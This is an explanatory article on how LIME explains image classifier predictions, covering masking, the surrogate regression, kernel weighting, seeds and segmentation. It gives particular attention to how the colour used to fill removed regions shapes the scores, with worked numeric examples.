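# LIME explanations for image classifiers and how they depend on the way image regions are removed

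## What LIME is for and why it needs images with parts missing

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. For an image, it gives each region a number that represents how much the region contributed to the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a photo of a dog in its owner's arms. If a model labels the photo correctly, it may have relied on the dog's snout, or it may have relied on the person, since people hold dogs in many photos. The label alone isn't enough to tell which, but one can remove the person from the photo and run the model again. If the label changes, the person seems to have mattered. One can then put the person back and remove the snout. LIME does this on a larger scale, with many regions and many altered copies of the photo. The paper's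 experiments used a thousand copies of each photo.

The difficulty lies in the words "take out". Nobody can take pixels out of a photo and leave nothing behind.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples held back from training, but this can mislead. The paper describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which got 94% of the held-back posts right. When LIME explained one of its predictions, the words that counted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about religion and atheism,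 the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers then deleted many such words by hand and trained a second version. It did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-back accuracy would have picked the version that was less accurate on the web pages.

By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method's many variants (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

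### Scores, segments and masks

An image classifier gives a score to every class on a fixed list. A standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained their networks on 1.28 million photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1000 classes. The last layer of ResNet-50 produces 1000 raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With only three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because of the division, a class's probability can change even if only another class's logit has changed. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the probability of a class, while Jain and colleagues explain its logit.

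A LIME explanation concerns one class at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photo for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME produced a separate explanation for each class. "Electric guitar" was the wrong answer, but its explanation highlighted the fretboard, so the mistake had an understandable cause.

ResNet-50 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and a list of 50,176 importance numbers, one per pixel, would be of no use to a human reader. LIME therefore works with segments, regions that it keeps or removes as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues use superpixels, which are irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. Jain and colleagues mostly use a grid of squares, 16 pixels on a side, which makes 196 segments. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per segment, where 1 means "keep"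 and 0 means "remove". LIME makes many random masks, records the classifier's score on each masked copy of the image, and fits a linear model, called the surrogate, that predicts the score from the mask. The surrogate's coefficient for a segment is that segment's LIME score, which is roughly how much the classifier's score rises when the segment is present.

"Local", in LIME's name, means that the surrogate has to match the classifier only near one image, meaning on copies of that image with some segments removed. A network with millions of parameters is far too complicated for a linear model to imitate everywhere, but a simple sum over segments may be adequate near one photo. An explanation of one dog photo therefore may not hold for the next. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter in one prediction and be unimportant to the model overall, or the reverse.

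LIME is model-agnostic, which means that it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs and treats a decision tree and a neural network alike. To test the effect of removing a segment from an image, LIME therefore has to represent the removal as an input that the classifier accepts.

Working in segments also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express it.

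### The husky and wolf study

Much of the hope that such explanations would expose bad image classifiers comes from one small experiment in the 2016 paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

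They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the classifier had labelled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it had labelled a wolf. The students had to say whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and judged by majority whether each student had named the snow or the background.

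| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large, but there are reasons for caution. The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment compared each student's answers before and after seeing the explanations, so a second look at the same photos may account for part of the change. Twelve students had already thought of the snow before seeing any explanations, so an attentive person could guess the flaw. The classifier's designers also knew beforehand that it relied on snow, so they could confirm that LIME had highlighted the right region, a check that isn't available to someone with an unfamiliar classifier.

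*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later, larger version of this experiment, which first appeared in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). The experiment used the same Inception model and a similar set of photos, and it measured how well 242 participants could predict the classifier's decisions. It also included a control condition with uninformative explanations, which made people worse at predicting the classifier. This suggests that a wrong explanation does more harm than no explanation.

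Flaws that nobody suspects are a harder test for explanations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports experiments on classifiers with a planted false clue, and a user study in which only one of two randomly assigned groups knew that there might be such clues. Explanations could reveal a visible clue when the practitioner knew what to look for, but the methods tested could not conclusively detect an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this finding. It presents a way of comparing explanation methods on the same task and argues that some of them may detect unknown clues. The husky and wolf result is an example of the easier case, in which the flaw is easy to see.

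All of these studies concern what people do with an explanation. The first question, though, is whether the explanation describes the classifier correctly, and for images that depends on how segments are removed.

### Why a word can go and a pixel cannot

Missingness is the absence of a feature from the input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, trace the idea to game theory, where it is well defined because a player is either in a coalition or out of it, and the game has a value in both cases. Most machine-learning models expect a value for every feature, so one has to replace a missing feature with a value meant to represent its absence, and the model may treat that value as real information. In their example, a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so entering zero, a natural choice for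 a missing value, would make the patient appear to be dying.

Removing part of an input is easier for text than for images. A film review with a word deleted is still a review, if sometimes an odd one, whereas a photo cannot have a region missing. For a classifier that only counts words, like several in the 2016 paper, the shortened review is an ordinary input. Jain and colleagues therefore treat removing words as easy. However, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) argue in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that omitting words from the sequences that modern language models process is often infeasible too, and in their own experiments they replace the word with a placeholder string.

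A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a value for every pixel. Its first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. Each filter covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels with three colour values per pixel, multiplies those 147 numbers by its weights and adds up the products. Skipping a missing number in this sum is the same as setting it to zero, and zero represents a colour. Kaiming He and colleagues subtract the mean from every pixel before the image enters the network, so in their network zero stands for the average colour at that spot. Skipping a region's pixels therefore amounts to covering it with a plain patch, and the filters also respond to the edge where the patch meets the rest of the photo.

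So something must replace the removed segment. This replacement is the fill, which many papers call the baseline. In the 2016 paper, the fill was gray. Black, random noise and blur are other common choices.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapts the transformer, a type of network from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It then adds to each token a second list that encodes the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 tokens when the patches are 16 pixels wide. The network treats these patches as a language model treats words. In its attention layers, every token draws on all the others, near or far, whereas each layer of a convolutional network has the arrangement of neighbouring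 pixels built into it. The attention layers can process any number of tokens.

Unlike ResNet-50, a vision transformer can leave out the tokens of a removed region and process the rest, which keep their original positions. Jain and colleagues call this dropping tokens. It needs no fill, but it does require access to the network's code, so LIME is then no longer strictly model-agnostic. If the network was trained only on complete images, a set of 150 tokens also differs from its training inputs. Whether that causes problems has to be measured.

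### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier's measured accuracy holds for inputs that resemble its training examples. ImageNet contains many photos of dogs but few, if any, of a dog next to a person whose chest is covered by a black rectangle. Researchers call such an image out-of-distribution because it differs in kind from the training data. A classifier that performs well on ordinary photos may not behave sensibly on it, but will still return a score, with no indication that the input is unusual.

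In a medical example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but the label changes to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumor is still visible. Across scans, blacking out patches pushed the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches where a tumor was most likely to be. This distortion is called missingness bias: the classifier reacts to whatever replaces the removed regions as well as to what remains visible. It occurred here in a vision transformer whose missing patches were filled with black instead of dropped as tokens, so the choice of architecture does not by itself remove the problem.

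LIME has no way of knowing about any of this. It records that the "tumor" score fell when a patch of healthy tissue went black, and the surrogate may then credit healthy tissue with being evidence for a tumor. For a single removed region, the arithmetic is as follows:

measured drop = (score with the region − score with nothing there) + (score with nothing there − score with the fill there)

The first bracket is the region's importance, which the user wants to know, and the second is the effect of the fill. LIME receives only their sum. In a made-up example, the logit for "dog" is 9 on the full photo, 6 with the owner blacked out and 8 with the owner grayed out. Covering the owner therefore lowers the logit by 3 or 1, depending on the fill color. The two brackets can't be computed separately for ResNet-50 because it can't score an image with nothing in that region.

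Jain and colleagues ran something close to the dog-and-owner test on 21,634 photos of people from MS-COCO, a collection in which a labelled box surrounds each object. They trained networks to list which of 80 kinds of object a photo contains, removed the people, and checked whether the list of other objects changed. It changed more often for a ResNet-50 when the people were blacked out than for a small vision transformer when their tokens were dropped. The ResNet-50 may rely more on people to recognise other things, or it may react to large black shapes. We can't tell which from this comparison, because the network and the removal method both differed. LIME scores are ambiguous in the same way. When LIME marks the owner as important for the answer "dog", the score may reflect the owner or whatever replaced the owner in the image.

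## Running LIME on an image, step by step

LIME takes a photo, a classifier and one class, and gives each segment of the photo a score. Each step is simple, but most involve a choice, and some of these choices change the scores more than a user might expect.

### From one photo to a thousand masked copies

LIME first divides the photo into segments called superpixels. Ribeiro's public lime library uses the quickshift algorithm by default. Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). It links each point to a nearby one in a denser part of this space, and pixels that are linked together form a superpixel. Quickshift has no setting for the number of superpixels, but in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments it produced about 60 per image on average.

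LIME then draws random masks. For each mask, the library flips a fair coin for every segment to decide whether to keep or remove it. Sixty segments allow more than 10¹⁸ different masks, so LIME tries only a sample, 1,000 by default. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead draw at random how many segments to keep, and then which ones. This difference affects how "local" the explanation is.

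For each mask, LIME makes a copy of the photo and fills in the removed segments. By default, the library fills each one with its own average colour, but the user can choose one fixed colour for all of them.

The classifier then scores every copy. According to the library's documentation, copied on uithub, the user supplies a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class. Scoring is the slow part of the run, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of masks. In 2016, explaining a single prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes.

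The result is a table in which each row holds one mask and the classifier's score for that masked image. The rest of the procedure is a regression on this table.

### Fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an image *x* as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

ξ(x) is the explanation, and *f* is the classifier's score for the chosen class. *G* is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, and *g* is one of them. *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* on altered copies of *x*, π determines how much each copy counts, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. "Argmin" picks the *g* that minimizes the sum in brackets.

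For images, *G* contains the linear models

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

with one term per segment. The mask is z′, and z′₁ is its entry for segment 1. The coefficient w₁ is the LIME score of segment 1. The intercept w₀ is the surrogate's prediction for an image with every segment removed. The 2016 paper measures the error of such a model with a weighted sum of squares:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

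The sum runs over all sampled masks, and *z* is the masked copy that belongs to mask z′. The weight of each copy is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where *D* is a distance between the original and the copy, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A copy identical to the original has weight 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if more than *K* segments have a nonzero coefficient, so the explanation can include at most *K* segments. Finding the best *K* segments exactly would take too long, so they choose segments with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. They then fit the coefficients of the chosen segments by ordinary least squares.

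The library's default is ridge regression, which keeps every segment and adds a penalty on large coefficients:

minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + λ · (w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + …)

The number λ controls the strength of the penalty. At the default values of λ = 1 and 1,000 masks, the penalty shrinks each LIME score by only about 1%, so Garreau and Mardaoui set λ to zero in their analysis.

In the last step, users of the library generally highlight the five segments with the largest positive LIME scores. For the guitar photo, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten segments per explanation and grayed out the rest of the picture. Segments with negative scores, which count against the class, can appear in another colour. A top-five display shows five segments whether their scores are large or barely above zero, so the scores are worth checking too.

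### An example with three segments

Suppose a photo has only three segments, A, B and C. The classifier's score is 4 if A and B are both visible, 1 if only one of them is, and 0 if neither is. C makes no difference. There are eight possible masks, so we can use all of them, with equal weights and no penalty.

In this balanced case, the LIME score of a segment is the average score of the four copies that contain it minus the average score of the four that don't. With A visible, the classifier gives 4 when B is also visible and 1 when it isn't, which averages 2.5. With A removed, it gives 1 when B is visible and 0 when it isn't, which averages 0.5. The LIME score of A is therefore 2. B also gets 2, by symmetry, and C gets 0. The scores of all eight copies average 1.5, so the surrogate needs an intercept of −0.5 to match that average.

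| Visible (with or without C) | Classifier | Surrogate | Classifier minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For the full photo, the surrogate gives 3.5 where the classifier gives 4. The gap comes from an interaction between A and B, not from sampling error, since the fit used every possible mask. Each contributes 1 on its own, and the two together contribute a further 2, which a sum of separate terms can't represent. The best fit gives half of this bonus to A and half to B and lowers the intercept, which leaves an error of 0.5 in every row.

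The example also shows how to read a LIME score. Removing A from the full photo lowers the classifier's score from 4 to 1, a drop of 3. Removing A when B is already gone lowers it from 1 to 0, a drop of 1. The LIME score of 2 is the average of these two drops, so it understates the effect of removing only A from the full photo by a third.

Subtracting the coefficients of removed features from the original probability sometimes gives a good estimate of the classifier's new output. In an example from a blog post in the library's files, the classifier assigned a newsgroup message to atheism with probability 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, and deleting both brought the probability close to the surrogate's prediction of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

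Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the sampled copies and showing the estimate to the user. This is sensible, but a high estimate doesn't guarantee that the simple reading is reliable. In the three-segment example, the surrogate accounts for 89% of the variance in the classifier's scores but still incorrectly predicts the effect of removing A.

### Settings in the library and in Jain et al.

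The table compares the library's defaults, as Garreau and Mardaoui described them in 2021, with the settings Jain and colleagues used in their main experiments.

| | Public lime library | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | Quickshift superpixels, about 60 per image | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels, 196 per image |
| Masks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score explained | Probability of the class | Logit of the class |
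| Regression | Ridge | Ridge |

Both regressions use 1,000 masks. With 60 segments and an intercept, that gives about 16 masks per unknown coefficient, while the 196-segment grid has about five. All else being equal, the grid's scores should therefore be noisier.

The choice between probability and logit affects how well a linear surrogate can fit. A logit can take any value, but a probability stays between 0 and 1, and a sum of LIME scores can fall outside that range, as the intercept of −0.5 in the example does.

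Defaults differ between packages, so a statement that someone "used LIME with default settings" means little without the name of the package. The documentation of DEEL, a research project on explainable machine learning, lists a version of LIME with only 150 masks, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 45. With 150 masks and a grid of 196 squares, the regression would have more unknowns than data points, and infinitely many surrogates would fit the scores perfectly. The ridge penalty would then determine which one the user sees.

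### How local the fit is

The weights π are supposed to make the explanation local, so that copies close to the original count most. The library measures distance on the masks and ignores the pixels. It takes the cosine distance between a mask and the mask that keeps everything. If *t* is the share of segments removed, this distance works out as 1 − √(1 − t), and the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

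where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. (The factor of 2 is absent from the 2016 formula, but it only rescales the width.) This gives the following weights:

| Share of segments removed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

A copy that has lost a tenth of its segments counts about twice as much as one that has lost half, which seems reasonable, but the library hardly ever draws copies that have lost so few. It removes each segment with probability one half, so when there are many segments, most masks remove close to half of them. With 196 segments, about 95% of masks remove between 84 and 112, and the weights of these masks only range from 0.62 down to 0.39. Among 1,000 masks, even the one that removes the fewest segments typically removes about 75, which is more than a third of the photo.

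Weighting moves the sample only slightly towards the original photo. Without weights, the average mask removes 98 of 196 segments. With them, it removes about 97, a shift of slightly less than one segment. This difference stays about the same with 60 segments or 500. The surrogate therefore describes how the classifier behaves on photos with about half their content gone. It is local in the sense that all the copies come from one photo, but it doesn't describe the effect of small changes to that photo.

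The three-segment example makes the kernel look more effective than it usually is, because one mask in eight leaves the photo complete. With the library's weights, A and B would get about 2.54 each instead of 2, and the surrogate would give 3.84 for the full photo, much closer to the true 4. (C would get 0.02 even though it is irrelevant, because a linear model can't fit the nonlinear score exactly.) With a realistic number of segments, most of this correction disappears.

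A narrower kernel doesn't solve the problem. At a width of 0.05, a handful of the 1,000 masks would get nearly all the weight, and even those would remove over a third of the segments. It would be better to draw different masks, as in the 2016 paper's sampling scheme, where about one mask in ten removes less than a tenth of the segments. Some of the altered images are then close enough to the original to get high weights.

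The library's distance counts removed segments and ignores their size, so a mask that removes the whole sky is as close to the original as one that removes a small pebble, if each is a single segment. *Image Segmentation*, in the documentation for another implementation, VisuaLIME, says this distance is a poor measure when segments differ greatly in size and recommends computing distances on the images instead. The 2016 paper computes them on the images, but then the weights also depend on the fill, since a black patch is usually further from the original pixels than a patch of their average colour.

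DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same library, in effect applies no weighting by default. Its default kernel width is 25, compared with the library's 0.25, and at that width every possible mask gets a weight above 0.999. The wrapper also draws 5,000 masks instead of 1,000. Its results come close to the equally weighted fit of the three-segment example. For most photos, the library's own results do too, so these differences are not grounds for calling the wrapper's results more local or less reliable.

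### What more masks can settle and what they can't

Because the masks are random, two runs on the same photo give different LIME scores. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the classifier's score is bounded, the LIME scores converge in probability to fixed values, one per segment, as the number of masks grows. With enough masks, two runs are therefore very likely to give nearly the same scores. The theorem covers the regression without the ridge penalty. For a given segmentation, fill and kernel width, the fixed values depend only on the classifier and the image.

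They also give a formula for the limit. In general it is a long combination of weighted averages, but if the kernel is so wide that all masks count equally, it reduces to

limit for segment j = 2 · (average score when j is visible − average score over all masks)

For segment A in the example, this is 2 · (2.5 − 1.5) = 2, as before.

The theorem is little help in choosing how many masks to draw, because the number that guarantees a given precision includes the factor d⁷ · exp(4/ν²), where *d* is the number of segments and ν is the kernel width. For 60 segments and the default width, this factor exceeds 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when there are many segments or the kernel is narrow. In practice, far fewer masks can be enough. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 masks on an image of a handwritten digit, using as the classifier a simple program that checks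 whether certain pixels are bright, and the LIME scores clustered around the predicted limits.

For smooth classifiers, an explanation method called integrated gradients can roughly approximate the limit with less computation. It averages the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight path from the filled image to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui summed its results over each superpixel, using 20 gradient computations where LIME used 1,000 queries. On InceptionV3, a large image network, the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical lists and random choice gives about 0.05. The results are similar, but not similar enough for one method to replace the other.

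Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks. In the three-segment example, the score of A would typically differ from its limit by about 0.03 with 1,000 random masks and by about 0.016 with 4,000.

More masks bring LIME closer to its limit, but the limit depends on the fill. Suppose the scores in the example came from a gray fill. With a black fill, the classifier might give a score of 2 instead of 0 when both A and B are removed. The average score with A removed would then be (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, while the average with A visible would still be 2.5, so the LIME score of A would fall from 2 to 1. Repeated runs with a million masks each would all give a score very close to 1, but their agreement would not show that a gray fill gives 2.

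Garreau and Mardaoui show that the limit LIME scores approach as more masks are drawn is linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's score is the sum of two parts, its LIME scores are the sums of the LIME scores for each part. The effect of the fill on the classifier's scores therefore enters the LIME scores as an added term, and drawing more masks only estimates this term more precisely. Stable results across seeds are evidence against sampling noise, but they don't show whether there is missingness bias.

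### Effects of the segmentation and the seed

The segmentation also changes the limit. Garreau and Mardaoui analyze a classifier that outputs 1 if a shape is complete and 0 otherwise, assuming a fill that erases the shape. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a LIME score of 1 and all others get 0, as one would want. If the shape extends over *p* superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) under a wide kernel. With two superpixels, each gets about 1/2, but with four, each gets about 1/8, which adds up to only 1/2. The score is split this way even if only a sliver of the shape falls in one of the superpixels. An object that the classifier needs may therefore look unimportant because the segmentation cut it into many pieces.

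How much this matters on real images depends on the kind of image. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in images of blood cells. They took 85 images of infected cells that the network had classified correctly, each with a single visible sign of infection, and marked that sign by hand. They then ran LIME with several superpixel algorithms and compared the top-ranked segment with the marked area using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover.

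| Superpixel algorithm | Mean overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb (joins pixels by comparing neighbours) | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC (clusters pixels around a regular grid of centres) | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed (grows segments outwards from seed points) | 0.98 |

The choice of segmentation algorithm clearly matters, but the ranking is somewhat suspect. Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise the overlap that the table reports, so the figures are probably too high. The largest improvement over the default came with tuning, and tuning alone raised quickshift from 0.52 to 0.89. The comparison also favours segments that fit the outline of a parasite, but even a perfect fit can misrepresent what the network relied on. Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse on images with large,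 uneven features, because it produces small segments of even size.

Newer segmentation models, which can outline whole objects, can replace quickshift in the first step. This changes the length of the masks, but the sampling, fill, weights and regression can stay the same. Whole-object segments should reduce the splitting problem, but they don't reduce the dependence on the fill, because coin flips still remove half of the image's area on average.

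The seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines which masks LIME draws. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested its influence on 1,735 ImageNet photos. They divided each photo into about 50 superpixels, ran LIME with five seeds, and compared the resulting maps by structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The average similarity was 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet, an older network, so the maps changed noticeably although only the seed differed. Structural similarity covers all segments, including those with scores near zero, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the top segments changed.

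Bansal and colleagues also measured the effect on explanation quality. Their Insertion score starts from a blank image, puts the pixels back in order of importance score, and records how quickly the class probability rises. The standard deviation of the Insertion score was 130.5 times as large when they varied the number of superpixels as when they varied the seed.

This ratio understates how much the seed matters for a single photo, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the Insertion score over all 1,735 photos before measuring how much it varied. A new seed improves some explanations and worsens others, so most of its effect cancels in the average, whereas changing the number of superpixels tends to push many photos' scores in the same direction. For a single photo explained on the ResNet-50, changing the seed gave the Insertion score a typical standard deviation of 0.04, around a mean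 of 0.72. If the seed's effects are independent from photo to photo, averaging over 1,735 photos shrinks them by a factor of about 42. Correcting for this lowers the ratio from 130.5 to roughly 3, which is a rough estimate but a better guide for explaining one photo.

Changing the seed can also change the segments. The code in Snyk's `lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm` passes a random seed to quickshift, and draws a new one if the user doesn't supply one. To measure sampling noise alone, one can compute the segments once, save them, and repeat only the later steps with different seeds.

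## Choosing how a segment is removed

Running LIME on a convolutional network requires choosing what to paint over a removed segment. The usual choices are black, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the segment itself, a random colour, random noise, and a blurred copy of the photo. With a vision transformer, one can also drop the segment's tokens. Each choice rests on an assumption about what an absent region looks like. The consequences are easiest to see on a classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

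### What the fill does to a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

f(x) = Σ aᵤ · xᵤ

Here xᵤ is the brightness of pixel *u*, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and aᵤ is the classifier's weight for that pixel. Let bᵤ be the brightness of the fill at the same spot. In a masked copy, a pixel of segment *j* has the value xᵤ if the mask entry z′ⱼ is 1 and bᵤ if it is 0, so its value is bᵤ + z′ⱼ · (xᵤ − bᵤ). Putting this into the classifier gives

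f(masked copy) = Σ aᵤbᵤ + Σ over segments *j* of z′ⱼ · [Σ over pixels *u* in *j* of aᵤ · (xᵤ − bᵤ)]

This is a constant plus one term per segment, which is exactly the form of LIME's surrogate. The surrogate can therefore fit every masked copy perfectly, and its coefficients are the brackets:

**LIME score of segment j = Σ over pixels u in j of aᵤ · (xᵤ − bᵤ)**

The intercept is the classifier's score for an image made only of fill.

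Garreau and Mardaoui proved the same formula for LIME's limit. They note that the kernel width does not appear in it. The surrogate fits every copy exactly, so it doesn't matter how much each copy counts. They also tested the formula on a handwritten digit, with a linear function whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. Five runs of LIME with a black fill matched the predicted scores. One superpixel lay in the region of large weights but contained only black pixels, and its LIME score was zero.

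Suppose a photo shows a dark dog (brightness 0.1), grass (0.6) and sky (0.9), each a single segment of uniform brightness. The classifier's weights add up to −5 over the dog, 2 over the grass and 1 over the sky. The dog's total weight is negative, so a darker dog raises the score. The full photo scores −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.6.

| Fill | Dog | Grass | Sky | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
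| White (1) | 4.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Each segment's own mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The values in each row add up to 1.6, and every row uses the same classifier. With a black fill, the dog counts against the class and the grass ranks first. With a white fill, the dog is the only segment that counts in favour of the class. Both rows are correct, because painting the dog black raises the score by 0.5 and painting it white lowers it by 4.5.

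The dog's scores under black and white differ by 5, the size of its weight, because the dog's own brightness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For a linear classifier, the difference between two plain fills therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to brightness in that place, and nothing about this particular photo. Averaging the two explanations still amounts to choosing a fill, because the average of the black and white rows equals the mid-grey row.

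The formula also shows why LIME resembles integrated gradients, which multiplies the classifier's averaged sensitivity to each pixel by the difference xᵤ − bᵤ. In a linear classifier that sensitivity is aᵤ everywhere, so summing these products over a segment gives exactly the segment's LIME score.

For neural networks, LIME and integrated gradients agree only approximately, and the agreement gets worse as the networks grow. On small CIFAR-10 photos, Garreau and Mardaoui found that the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with twelve layers. Among ImageNet networks, the overlap was 0.35 for InceptionV3 and 0.42 and 0.43 for two others. The methods do not agree at all for a random forest, because its output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero and integrated gradients gives zero everywhere.

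Much of the published reasoning about fills, including *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, concerns integrated gradients. That paper's points about colour apply exactly to LIME if the classifier is linear. For a deep network, they are a good guide to what may go wrong, but they can't be used to predict LIME's scores.

### Black, and why zero seems neutral

Black is popular because computers usually store it as zero. In a linear classifier, a pixel of value 0 contributes nothing, because its weight is multiplied by 0. The same holds for a network whose layers only multiply, add and set negative results to zero. Such a network gives an all-black image a logit of 0 for every class, and with 1000 classes, softmax turns these equal logits into a neutral prediction of 0.001 for each class.

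Jain and colleagues point out that the choice of black is still arbitrary if the model has additive bias terms or if only part of the image is black. A bias term is a constant that a layer adds after multiplying its inputs by weights. If a unit in the first layer computes 2x + 0.3, a black pixel (x = 0) produces 0.3, and later layers process this value like any other signal. The logits for a black image are generally unequal as a result, so black favours some classes over others.

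Blacking out part of an image creates false edges even in a network without bias terms. Suppose a small filter detects edges by subtracting the brightness of the left pixel from that of the right one. On uniformly bright grass, it computes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If the left pixel is blacked out, it computes 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, which signals a strong edge. The black pixel contributes zero, so nothing cancels the grass pixel's 0.6. Nearly every copy LIME makes is partly masked and therefore contains such edges.

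The colour that zero represents is also a matter of convention. If the software stored photos as negatives, with 0 for white and 1 for black, the linear classifier above would need weights of 5, −2 and −1 and a bias term of −2 to give the same scores. It would be the same classifier, but filling a segment with zeros would turn it white instead of black. In practice, a zero entered after the software has subtracted the average colour is a shade of grey. A "zero fill" reported in a paper may therefore be black or grey, depending on when the software applied the mask.

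A black fill is the same for every photo, is easy to reproduce, and retains none of the removed pixels. Its obvious weakness, as in the handwritten digit example, is that a region that is already black gets a score of zero however the classifier uses it.

### The dataset mean and random colours

Filling a segment with the dataset's mean colour is based on the assumption that the average of all regions best represents an unknown region. For a linear classifier, the LIME score is then the amount by which the segment's contribution exceeds that of an average segment in the same place. If the mean brightness is 0.45, the dog in the example scores 1.75, the grass 0.3 and the sky 0.45. A mean-colour fill also tends to create weaker edges than a black one. Next to grass of brightness 0.6, the small edge filter responds with 0.15 to a mean-coloured pixel and with 0.6 to a black one.

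An average can be untypical. If a pixel is dark in half of the photos and bright in the other half, its mean is a grey that never occurs at that pixel. A flat grey square is also rare in real photos, and a network trained on photos has had little reason to learn to ignore one. Grey fill also barely changes a region that is already grey, so LIME may give too little credit to a grey road or an elephant.

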